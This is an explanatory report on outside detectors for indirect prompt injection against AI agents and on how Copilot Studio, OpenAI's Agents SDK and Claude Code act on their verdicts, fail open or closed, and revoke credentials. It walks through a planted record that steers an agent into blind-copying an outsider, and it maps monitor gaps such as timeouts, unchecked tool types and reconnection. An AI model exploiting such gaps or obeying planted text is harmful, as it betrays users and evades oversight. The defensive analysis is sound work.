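# Detecting prompt injection from outside an AI agent and halting the agent

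## Prompt injection, agents and outside detectors

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some content and proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file that redirect the agent from its user's task when it reads them. One defence is a detector, a program or model separate from the agent that checks whether an injection is present or has taken effect. A detector protects anyone only if other software acts on its output, for example by refusing the agent's next action or ending its run.

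The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), still calls the problem unsolved. Fogel adds that a successful injection, which once produced a bad answer, can now set off a chain of real actions.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or sending an email. For a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model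 again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single request before the model returns a final message.

The model only emits text, and ordinary software carries out the actions it proposes, so a detector can check each action before it runs. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. A sentence planted in one tool's output therefore goes back to the model at every later step, at least until the software condenses a long conversation.

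The running example comes, with one addition, from Microsoft's developer documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building business agents. A user types "Send an email to the customer" and, when the agent asks which customer, names John Doe. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Read: the model receives the user's messages and the descriptions of its tools.
2. Propose: the model requests a lookup of John Doe's email address.
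3. Execute: the software runs the lookup.
4. Read the result: the record contains the customer's address and, next to it, a planted sentence asking for an outside address in blind copy.
5. Propose again: the model requests the "Send email" tool, with the customer in the "to" field and the outsider in the "bcc" field.

If nothing intervenes, the software sends the email. The customer cannot see the blind copy, and the user hears only that the agent has done the job. Microsoft's sample includes the outsider's address but doesn't explain how it got there; the planted record is this report's addition. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated a similar attack. He planted customer records that Salesforce's Einstein assistant read, which rerouted customer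 contacts through an attacker's domains.

### Direct and indirect injection

Direct and indirect injection differ in who writes the hostile text. In a direct injection, the user of the system types it, usually to get past the developer's restrictions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an indirect injection as one in which a third party puts the text into a resource that the system will read. The user is often the victim. Sources differ on what "prompt injection" means on its own. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term to any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, whereas OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

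When a third party is the attacker, a detector can compare the agent's proposed tool call with what the user asked for. For example, if the user asked the agent to email John Doe, the email should go to John Doe. If the user is the attacker, the request is itself suspect, but the operator can ban the user's account. There may be no account to ban when the attack comes from a third party.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

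The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its position on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The article starts with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Developers can properly prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database can never interpret the data as a command.

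Language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, with no built-in way to mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in conventional programs, but David C argues that they may never fully fix it in language models.

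NIST also attributes the flaw to models combining the data channel and the instruction channel, but likens it to SQL injection, a comparison David C considers dangerous. The NCSC worries that developers who accept the comparison will expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection and build their systems accordingly.

Training has made models more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that newer models are less likely to obey bare commands on a web page, and that most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Attackers have responded by moving towards social engineering. One planted email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in half of the test runs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees against injection are "challenging". Some attacks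 will therefore get past the model, so defenders need a safeguard that works even when the model fails to resist.

### Why the check sits outside

Once the agent has read the planted record, the attack has reached the model, so asking the same model whether its next step is sound means relying on the part most likely to be compromised. Testing the agent before release is not enough either, because its behaviour depends on content that nobody has written yet. Microsoft (2026) therefore argues for checking each action at run time, before it executes.

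A separate detector can also use different input from the agent it checks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the model that plans Chrome's actions is inherently vulnerable because it must read untrusted pages. Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot poison it directly. Google has since presented the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

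Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's own prose. Withholding the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve its actions. When Anthropic tested alternatives on a set of actions in which the agent had overstepped its user's wishes, adding the prose and outputs made the classifier perform worse. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

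In the running example, such a classifier could detect that the user never mentioned a second recipient, but it could not check the address in the "to" field against the customer record, because this isolation keeps it from receiving the record. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of provenance and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection.

A more basic objection comes from NIST, which warns that attackers can target detection systems too, and that these systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. The risk applies here because Google built Chrome's critic with Gemini, the model family it guards, and Anthropic's classifier runs on a Claude model. Isolation keeps the hostile text away from the detector but doesn't correct a misjudgement that both models share. Partly for this reason, David C puts more weight on safeguards that use no language model and limit what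 the system can do. A fixed rule against blind-copying outside addresses would stop the attack in the running example without judging anyone's intentions, but it would also block every legitimate blind copy to an outside address.

### Where a detector can look

The loop offers several points of inspection, and a detector's position largely determines what it can catch.

A content detector judges what the agent is about to read or has just read, such as the customer record returned by the lookup in the running example. Anthropic's coding agent has a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the prompt. Parker describes a classifier in Chrome that checks each page while the planning model is already working on it, and prevents actions based on content it has flagged. A content detector can catch an injection before the agent proposes any action, but it has to recognise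 the injection from the text, which is difficult. OpenAI reports that input filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a note in a customer record asking for a blind copy to some address could be legitimate.

An action detector can examine the proposed tool call and flag an unexplained recipient without finding the planted sentence. The information it receives varies considerably between products, even at the same point in the loop. Copilot Studio can send a detector the user's message, recent conversation, earlier tool outputs and the values the agent wants to use. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the company's detector analyses only the tool's name and input parameters. That detector can apply a policy about who may appear in a "bcc" field, but it cannot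 determine whether this user wanted a blind copy.

Some agents operate a computer through its display, so detectors can also check the screen for injections. Hostile text on the screen reaches the agent as part of an image, where a scanner built for text will not find it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes classifiers that scan what the tool returns, including screenshots. In a 2025 version of the documentation, Anthropic explained that if a screenshot was flagged, the model would ask the user for confirmation before its next action, and acknowledged that this would not suit every deployment. Scanning screenshots can still miss injections because, as OWASP points out, injected text need not be visible to people. An agent that also reads a page's underlying text can take in instructions that no screenshot shows.

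The last place a detector can look is the agent's behaviour after execution. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. When one of Anthropic's coding agents delegates work to a second agent, a classifier reviews the second agent's full action history before the results go back. In the running example, the email has already been sent by this stage, and a detector can only help to prevent the next one. This is why Fogel, in Infosecurity Magazine's report, calls for monitoring that runs at the same speed as the agents.

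Vendors combine these positions. Anthropic, for example, lists content classifiers, action screening and computer-use safeguards for Cowork, its agent for office work.

### Verdict and enforcement

A detector outputs a verdict, which other software must act on. In the running example, the detector sends Copilot Studio a short message with a true-or-false "block" field. The message may include a reason, such as a noncompliant address in the "bcc" field. Copilot Studio then runs the tool or skips it. This makes Copilot Studio the enforcement point, the software that receives the verdict and can stop something. Blocking means refusing one tool call or withholding one piece of content, while halting means stopping the agent's whole run by pausing it, ending it or cutting its access.

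Systems respond differently when a detector flags an attack. When Anthropic's probe flags a web page, the software attaches a warning to the page and passes both to the agent, which carries on. Other products refuse the action, and some responses go as far as revoking a credential. If a detector flags nine attacks in ten but only triggers a warning, the share of attacks that fail may be different, so testers also need to measure that share.

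### Counting a detector's errors

Four measures describe how often verdicts are right, and a small test is enough to show them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran an open-source content detector on 50 business documents that a language model had generated from templates, 30 of them with injections. The paper gives a recall of 0.733 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.815. Only one set of whole numbers fits those figures:

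| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with an injection | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Harmless documents | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 22 of 30, or 73%.
- The miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through: 8 of 30, or 27%. Some sources call this the false-negative rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 2 of 20, or 10%. Some sources call this the false-positive rate.
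- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks: 22 of 24, or 92%.

The researcher tested a detector from their own project, and the test was small. It included 20 harmless documents, so one more false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by five percentage points.

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to live traffic unless attacks are about as common there. In this test 60% of the documents carried an injection, but few real inboxes have such a high share. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, scanned 100,000 documents of which 100 carried an injection. It would catch about 73 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 92% to below 1%.

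The other measures can also rest on very different amounts of evidence within one study. Anthropic measured its action classifier's false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls, but measured one of its miss rates on only 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. With so few actions, one extra miss raises the rate by almost two percentage points.

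## Product documentation: how a detector's verdict stops an agent

Vendors' enforcement points respond to a detector's verdict in very different ways. Public documentation describes this step for Copilot Studio, OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Documentation is weaker evidence than a test because it shows only what a vendor intends its software to do, and some of these pages contradict each other.

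### The range of responses

In the running example, the agent has read the planted customer record and is about to send an email with an outsider in blind copy. The enforcement point could respond in six ways, from mildest to most severe:

1. Add a warning: the agent receives the record with a note that the content is suspect. Claude Code does this when its probe flags a tool's output. The agent can still send the blind copy.
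2. Remove content: the agent receives a short rejection message in place of the record. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the checks in the Agents SDK, describes this option for tool outputs. The planted sentence never reaches the agent, but neither does the customer's address.
3. Block one call: the software refuses the "Send email" call and the loop carries on. The agent may try again without the blind copy, or it may look for another way to reach the outsider.
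4. Pause for a person: the run waits until someone approves or rejects the call, as OpenAI describes for sensitive actions such as cancelling an order. This helps only if the person reads the request, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
5. End the run: the software stops the loop and the model gets no further turn. The customer receives no email either.
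6. Kill the process: the software terminates the program that runs the loop. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to do this after repeated blocks if no person was there to ask.

Pausing the run, ending it and killing the process are all halts. After a warning or a single blocked call, the model keeps running with the planted sentence still in its prompt, so it may try again. A halt limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector. The chance of at least one getting through would be 14% if the software halted the agent after three attempts, and 64% if it allowed 20. One agent's attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the real gap may be smaller.

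None of the six responses recalls a sent email or withdraws the agent's access. A token the agent held stays valid after the agent's process ends, unless someone revokes it separately.

### Copilot Studio: the request and the reply

Copilot Studio has built-in protection against prompt injection. It also lets an organisation connect an external detector, which can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or one the organisation writes itself. Microsoft announced this option as a public preview that would reach all customers by 10 September 2025. On its page for administrators, Microsoft still labels it a preview feature and says such features aren't meant for production use.

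The detector is a web service with two addresses. Copilot Studio uses the first, "validate", during setup to confirm that the detector is reachable. It calls the second, "analyze-tool-execution", every time the agent intends to use a tool. In Microsoft's sample, the request has these parts:

| Part of the request | Content in the running example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "Send an email to the customer" | Yes |
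| Agent's reasoning | "User wants to notify customer" | No |
| Recent chat | The exchange in which the user names John Doe | No |
| Earlier tool outputs | The result of the address lookup | No |
| Tool definition | "Send email", with "to" and "bcc" as inputs | Yes |
| Input values | The customer's address and the outsider's address | Yes |
| Metadata | Identifiers for the agent and the conversation | Yes |

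The optional parts matter most for comparing the call with the user's wishes. The recent chat identifies the customer, which the user's message alone doesn't do. The earlier tool outputs show that the lookup returned one address, while the agent is now trying to use two. Developers should also test that their detector receives those outputs, because the same page calls the field "previousToolOutputs" in the sample and "previousToolsOutputs" in the reference table.

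A detector that reads everything has more evidence, but the attacker may have written some of it. The earlier tool outputs would include the planted sentence, and the attack may already have redirected the model that produces the agent's reasoning. Anthropic and Google withhold this kind of material from their own action detectors. Copilot Studio sends it, and Microsoft doesn't let customers customise what it shares, so whoever builds the detector decides whether to use it.

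A detector's vendor may choose to ignore most of the fields Microsoft lists. CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs, though it also logs the user's latest message and the conversation history. Administrators therefore have to check a detector's own documentation to find out what it examines.

The reply is much simpler than the request. Its only required field is "blockAction", which is either true or false, so the detector can't choose a middle option such as sending the email without the blind copy. CrowdStrike explains that Copilot Studio accepts a decision only on the whole tool call. If an administrator selects a rule that would transform the data, the rule works in report-only mode and the call goes ahead. A rule written to remove the outsider's address would therefore report the problem, but the email would still go to that address.

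The reply also has no field for ending the conversation. But each request carries a conversation identifier, so a detector could effectively halt the agent by remembering the identifier and refusing every later call in that conversation. Microsoft describes a similar response by Defender, which detects when an outsider is probing a public chatbot to find out what it can do and then blocks the resulting tool calls.

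How much a block prevents also depends on which call the detector stops. Microsoft gives two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a hostile email to an invoice mailbox contains instructions for a finance agent to search its knowledge base for sensitive information and send it out. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the information. In the other, a malicious insider plants instructions in a SharePoint document, and the agent reads a confidential file that the insider can't open. Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents. The file stays inside the organisation, but its contents are already in the agent's prompt, so the detector must classify every later call correctly to keep them from leaving.

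Some activity never reaches the detector. Copilot Studio doesn't call it for "classic" agents, which follow fixed, hand-written conversation flows. For other agents, it calls the detector only before a tool runs, so nothing checks the tool's output until the agent proposes its next call.

### Copilot Studio: late replies

The detector has one second to answer. Microsoft's developer page and launch announcement both state that if the reply is late, the agent behaves as if the answer were "allow" and runs the tool. A detector that identifies the blind copy after 1.2 seconds therefore does not stop the email.

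The administrator's page is less clear. Microsoft describes a setting called "Set error behavior", which applies when the detector doesn't respond in time or returns an error. By default the agent carries on, but the administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. A note further down the page says that if no decision arrives within one second, the tool runs as planned, and it makes no exception for administrators who have chosen to block.

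CrowdStrike's account matches the setting. CrowdStrike says that if the detector has not responded after one second, Copilot Studio applies the behaviour the administrator configured, and that under "Block the query" the agent stops and notifies the user. The most likely explanation is that the note and the developer page describe only the default, but Microsoft does not say so. An organisation that relies on "Block the query" should test it with a detector that deliberately responds late.

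The time limit also lowers the detector's effective recall under the default setting. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of attacks and answers 98% of requests in time. If its delays are unrelated to the content, it will stop about 88% of attacks. A test that ignores response times would measure 90%.

### Copilot Studio: a skipped tool or a stopped agent

Microsoft's pages also differ on what happens after a block. According to the developer page, the agent skips the tool, and CrowdStrike uses the same word. According to the administrator page, the agent "immediately stops processing" and notifies the user that their message is blocked. The launch announcement also says the agent stops.

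The documentation for individual detectors doesn't settle how much a verdict stops. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, which covers Defender, says that the tool call is blocked before it runs and that the user is told their message was blocked. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* refers to blocking "a prompt request", which seems to cover more than a single tool call.

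In the running example, if Copilot Studio only skips the call, the model can propose the email again without the blind copy, and John Doe gets his message. If it stops the agent, he gets nothing until the user tries again. Both descriptions could be accurate if Copilot Studio skips the tool and then ends the agent's turn with an error message. That reading fits most of the pages, but it leaves open whether the user's next message starts a new conversation or continues one that still contains the planted record.

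An agent may also have no user to notify. In the invoice scenario, an incoming email starts the agent and nobody is watching the conversation. Administrators can find the block in the agent's activity history, and Defender raises an alert marked as informational. Microsoft warns that without a separate connection to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but the alerts don't appear in its portal. An organisation's security team could therefore miss an attack that Defender is blocking.

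### Tripwires in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In the Agents SDK, developers write the detector themselves as a guardrail, a function that inspects some text and may use a model to judge it. If the guardrail finds a problem, it triggers a tripwire. The runner, the code that operates the agent loop, then throws an exception, which interrupts the program's normal execution and halts the run.

The exception returns control to the developer's program, which determines what happens next. The samples in OpenAI's guide catch the exception and print a message. A program could instead start a new run with the same conversation, and the model would then receive the planted text again. The SDK guarantees only that the run ends, so the developer has to make sure that the attack doesn't continue in a new one.

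A guardrail's effectiveness depends on where the developer places it as well as what it checks. Input guardrails examine the user's initial input, and only for the first agent in a workflow. Output guardrails examine the final answer, and only for the last agent. An indirect injection arrives between these two points. In the running example, an input guardrail would receive a harmless request to email a customer, and an output guardrail would receive a report that the agent had sent the email.

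Developers can cover the gap by attaching a tool guardrail to a particular tool. The guardrail can run before the tool executes, when it could check the "bcc" field, or afterwards, when it could check the customer record. It can allow the call or output, reject it with a message while the run continues, or throw an exception that ends the run.

Input guardrails also have a timing problem. By default, the runner starts them at the same time as the model, to save the user from waiting. If the guardrail is slower than the model, events can unfold as follows:

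1. The runner starts the guardrail and the model together.
2. The model proposes a tool call and the software executes it.
3. The guardrail finishes its check and triggers the tripwire.
4. The run halts, but the tool has already acted.

OpenAI's guide says that tools may already have run by the time the guardrail triggers. Developers can prevent this by setting "runInParallel" to false, which makes the model wait for the guardrail. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and recommends running in parallel, the default, when speed matters more. This timing problem mainly concerns hostile text that is present from the start, such as in a document the user has pasted into the request. An input guardrail won't check a record that the agent looks up later, even if the model waits for the guardrail to finish.

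Tool guardrails apply to functions that the developer has defined with the SDK's standard method. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide also lists handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, as an exception, and says that an agent wrapped as a tool doesn't directly offer the guardrail options. Even a careful check on the "Send email" function could be ineffective, because an agent with access to a shell may be able to send email from there.

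OpenAI also publishes a separate package with a ready-made injection detector, which runs before and after each tool call and compares the action with the user's intent. According to OpenAI, the package by default rejects the offending call or output and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. To halt the agent instead, developers have to turn on the "block_on_tool_violations" setting. OpenAI uses the name "guardrail" both for this detector and for its other mechanism, which ends the run.

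Because the developer writes the final comparison, a small mistake can disable the check. A sample in one OpenAI guide is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but it triggers the tripwire when the checking model answers that a request is not homework. The equivalent sample in OpenAI's other guide has the correct comparison. Both samples also treat a missing answer from the checking model as a pass, so developers who copy either one would need to change that line if they want a missing answer to stop the run.

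### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode spares Claude Code users from approving each risky action. It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, and interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in it. It uses a content detector to issue warnings and an action detector to block actions.

The content detector is the probe. It warns the agent to keep to what the user asked for, and the outcome depends on whether the model follows the warning.

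The classifier is the action detector, but many calls never reach it. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set to allow, refuse or ask about a particular action. It then approves most read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. Anthropic designed it with two stages, the first of which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If the first stage decides to block, the model reasons about the same material before making a final decision. This second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

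The classifier doesn't receive tool results or the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it doesn't receive read-only lookups either, but it does receive the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Developers can supply some of the missing context through a hook, which is their own code that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in the loop. In the running example, a hook could give the classifier the address the lookup returned, so that it could check the "to" field. The hook would have to pass on only the address, because copying the whole record would also give the classifier the attacker's sentence.

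When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as the result of that call, usually with the name of the rule the call broke. The refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic lets the agent continue so that a false alarm doesn't end a long task. The user can clear some blocks by explicitly approving that action. For other blocks, such as one on sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

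A limit on repeated denials supplements this approach. In Anthropic's original design, the system stopped the model and brought in a person after three consecutive denials or 20 in total. If Claude Code was running unattended, it terminated the process instead. Anthropic called the limit a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want.

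The classifier also has gaps. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review the calls inside it. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier does a final review of that work, but Anthropic explains that a flagged report still reaches the first agent, with a security warning at the top.

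### Changes to auto mode since August 2026

The most important change is that Claude Code no longer ends the process when an unattended run reaches the limit on repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the latest action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. In an interactive session, reaching the limit still pauses auto mode and brings back permission prompts.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't say when this change was made. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website updated on 19 September 2026, still says that repeated blocks abort an unattended session. Either the change came later or the page was out of date. Anyone who set up unattended runs relying on the original design should check what their version does.

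An unattended agent under the influence of an injection no longer has a limit on its number of attempts, so it can keep proposing actions for as long as its run lasts. The classifier judges each action separately, and harm can still follow only if it lets one through. Removing the limit matters because a single miss can be enough.

The way Claude Code requests a check has also changed. It used to send its own requests to the classifier, but in many sessions it now asks Anthropic's server to review actions as part of the main model's requests. *Claude Code Auto Mode* states that this became the default in version 2.1.278, the September update. Anthropic says that tool results are stripped from "the classifier requests sent by Claude Code itself", but gives no corresponding list for the server's review. The main model's requests contain tool results because the model needs them to do its work.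 The server may well remove them before it reviews an action, but the documentation establishes the classifier's isolation only for the older route.

On the newer route, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it. Anthropic says that after ten responses in a row without a verdict, auto mode stops the agent's turn, and an unattended run ends with an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each of these actions but never stopped the turn.

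After these changes, an unattended run continues through any number of block verdicts but ends after ten consecutive responses with no verdict. A broken detector therefore halts the agent more reliably than one that has repeatedly found something wrong. There is a practical reason for the difference: an agent can try something else after a refusal but can do little while the detector is down.

Anthropic's release notes for November 2026 list further changes toward refusing calls when in doubt. Since 6 November, when the server can't check a call in some sessions with telemetry turned off, Claude Code asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back to the older classifier. A setting added the same day denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, so the agent can carry on with something else.

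### When the detector gives no answer

A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when the detector gives no answer, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Copilot Studio fails open by default, so if its external detector goes down, agents keep working without that protection and users notice no difference. Auto mode's classifier fails closed, so if it goes down, the agent can't take actions that need the classifier's approval.

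Anthropic limits the disruption from failing closed by sending only some actions to the classifier. During an outage, the agent can still read files and edit them inside the working directory, and Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later. Copilot Studio checks every tool call with its external detector, so failing closed there would stop an agent from using any tool. This may be one reason Microsoft chose the opposite default, although Microsoft doesn't give a reason.

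A product can fail open in one place and closed in another. If the classifier is unavailable when a second agent finishes its work, Claude Code delivers that agent's report with a note advising the first agent to verify it. Hooks are a more serious case, because an organisation may use one to connect its own detector to an agent built on Anthropic's Agent SDK. Before 3 November 2026, the action went ahead if the hook's code failed. On that date Anthropic added an option, "onFailure", that developers can set to "block" so that a failed hook stops the action. Without that setting, the organisation's detector still fails open, even if auto mode's own classifier fails closed in the same session.

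A system that pauses an agent to ask a person needs a similar rule in case nobody responds. Claude Code has one for commands that would delete critical directories, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, it gives the user two minutes to answer the prompt in the terminal, then denies the command and lets the agent continue. After three unanswered prompts, it stops prompting and denies such commands immediately.

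The table compares the main detectors in the three products.

| Detector | What it sees | When it acts | What it stops | If it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio: external detector | The user's message, the tool and its inputs; optionally recent chat, the agent's reasoning and earlier tool outputs | Before each tool call | The call, and possibly the agent's turn | The call runs by default; "Block the query" should refuse it, but Microsoft's pages conflict |
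| Agents SDK: input guardrail | The user's initial input | Alongside the model by default | The run, though tools may already have acted | The developer's code decides; OpenAI's samples let the run continue |
| Agents SDK: tool guardrail | A call to one function tool, or its output | Before or after the tool runs | The call, the output or the whole run | The developer's code decides |
| Claude Code: probe | Tool outputs | Before the agent reads them | Nothing; it adds a warning | Not specified |
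| Claude Code: classifier | The user's messages, most tool calls and CLAUDE.md, at least in requests that Claude Code sends itself | Before most actions that could do damage | The call; after 3 consecutive or 20 total blocks, auto mode pauses if a person is present | Claude Code denies the call; under server review, ten responses in a row without a verdict end the turn |

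## Technical standards: how a connection or session is ended

After a product ends an agent's run, the agent's credentials still work. Technical standards add a way to cut the agent off from the services it uses, by closing a network connection, revoking a credential or both. A mail service, for example, can then refuse the agent even if the software running the agent ignores the halt. Engineers designed the most mature of these standards for people logging in to websites, and using them against prompt injection is still a proposal.

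### Which connection to close

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) describes an agent's links with its user, its language model, and the tools and services it calls. It treats these tools and services as one category, but when halting an agent, it helps to separate tool servers, which carry out actions for the agent, from websites that the agent reaches directly.

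| Connection | What closing it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | New instructions and reports to the user | The whole loop, if the agent runs on a server |
| Agent to model | The next proposal, so the loop stalls | A tool call already sent; sub-agents with their own link to a model |
| Agent to tool server | The open request, if the server can still cancel it | Finished work; other open streams; sub-agents' calls |
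| Agent to the internet | Direct visits to websites and uploads | Tool servers with their own internet access |

None of these closures changes the agent's credentials. Suppose someone cuts one connection in the running example just after the agent has sent its "Send email" request. If they cut the user's connection, the email still goes out, but the user isn't told. Cutting the connection to the model keeps the agent from proposing another step, but the mail server already has the request. Cutting the agent's internet access doesn't stop the email if the mail server has its own route to the internet. Closing the connection to the mail server might stop the email if the server hasn't sent it yet.

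Kasselman and colleagues explain that intermediaries, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, often end one encrypted connection and start another. Closing the agent's side may therefore leave the connection to the tool server open.

### Closing a connection to a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its *Streamable HTTP* page sets out the rules that have applied to remote tool servers since the revision of 28 July 2026. The agent's software sends each tool call as a separate web request, and the server can hold a response stream open while it works. If the agent's software closes that stream, the server must treat this as cancelling that one request. The server must then send no further messages about the request, and it "should" stop work as soon as practical, a wording that allows exceptions.

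Cancelling one call leaves the agent's other calls running. It also leaves open any long-lived stream that the agent's software has requested for notices, such as one about a change to the list of tools. For tool servers on the same machine, the Model Context Protocol has the agent's software cancel a request by sending a cancellation message with the request's identifier, rather than by closing a stream.

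Until July 2026, a remote MCP server could group an agent's calls into a session, which the agent's software could end with a single delete request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists the removal of these sessions. Every request now carries what the server needs to handle it, and any request can go to any copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes large services easier to run, but a detector no longer has an MCP session to end.

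Servers that need to keep information between calls issue a handle, such as an identifier for an open browser, and the model passes it back as an ordinary input. The handle is in the agent's prompt, so it outlasts the connection. An agent that reconnects could keep using the same browser unless the server also checks who is using the handle.

Under the older rules, a dropped connection was not a sign that anything was wrong. Hefner (2025), in *Support SSE polling via server-side disconnect*, proposed that servers begin each stream with an identifier so that the agent's software would be ready to reconnect if the server disconnected. The proposal became part of the standard. A server that closed a stream to stop an agent would have looked the same as one that closed it to save resources.

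### Why the credential has to go too

A tool server checks the access token sent with each request to decide whether to accept it. The token records what the agent may do, and closing a connection doesn't change the token. The agent's software can open a new connection, present the same token and continue. The attacker needs no skill for this, because network software routinely retries after a dropped connection.

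Revoking the token at its issuer solves the problem only if the tool server finds out. Kasselman and colleagues describe two kinds of token, which differ in this respect:

- An opaque token is meaningless to the tool server, which has to ask the issuer whether it is active. Once the issuer revokes it, the next such check fails.
- A self-contained token carries its permissions and a signature. The tool server can verify it alone, so it may go on accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

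API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* gives the example of a token that is valid for an hour, with something going wrong after forty minutes. A server that never checks the token with the issuer would accept it for another twenty minutes. The problem grows when many organisations rely on the same credentials. Okta, which sells identity software, describes an incident in which attackers used a compromised integration with the product Drift to get into hundreds of organisations. The organisations validated Drift's tokens without coordinating with each other.

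Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which they call an alternative to explicit revocation. If a token expires after five minutes, an attacker can misuse it for at most five minutes. But their design also renews credentials automatically before they expire, so the issuer still has to learn of the attack and refuse the next renewal.

Sub-agents may hold separate tokens. *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics*, a little-known proposal from AEGIS, requires revocation to reach every agent that received its authority from the first agent, directly or through other agents. Sub-agents would keep any permissions they received independently. If a sub-agent in the running example had its own permission to send email, it could still send email after the first agent's access was revoked.

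### From a detector's finding to the end of a session

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one service to notify another of a security event. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those events, including one for a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page reports that some of the largest cloud services use the framework for alerts about their users. The foundation approved the final specifications on 2 September 2025.

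The sender of an event is the transmitter and the recipient is the receiver. In the running example, the transmitter could be the company's identity provider, the service that issues the agent's credentials, and the receiver could be the mail server. The process would then run as follows:

1. Subscribe: before any attack, the mail server asks the identity provider for a stream of session-revoked events.
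2. Detect: the detector flags the outsider's address and passes its finding to the identity provider. CAEP doesn't define this step, so the company has to build it.
3. Revoke and sign: the identity provider revokes the agent's session and records this in a security event token, a short signed message.
4. Deliver: the identity provider pushes the token to the mail server, or the mail server polls for it.
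5. Verify: the mail server checks the signature against the identity provider's public key. Without this check, anyone could forge an event and shut down the agent.
6. Act: the mail server finds the matching session, ends it and refuses further requests.

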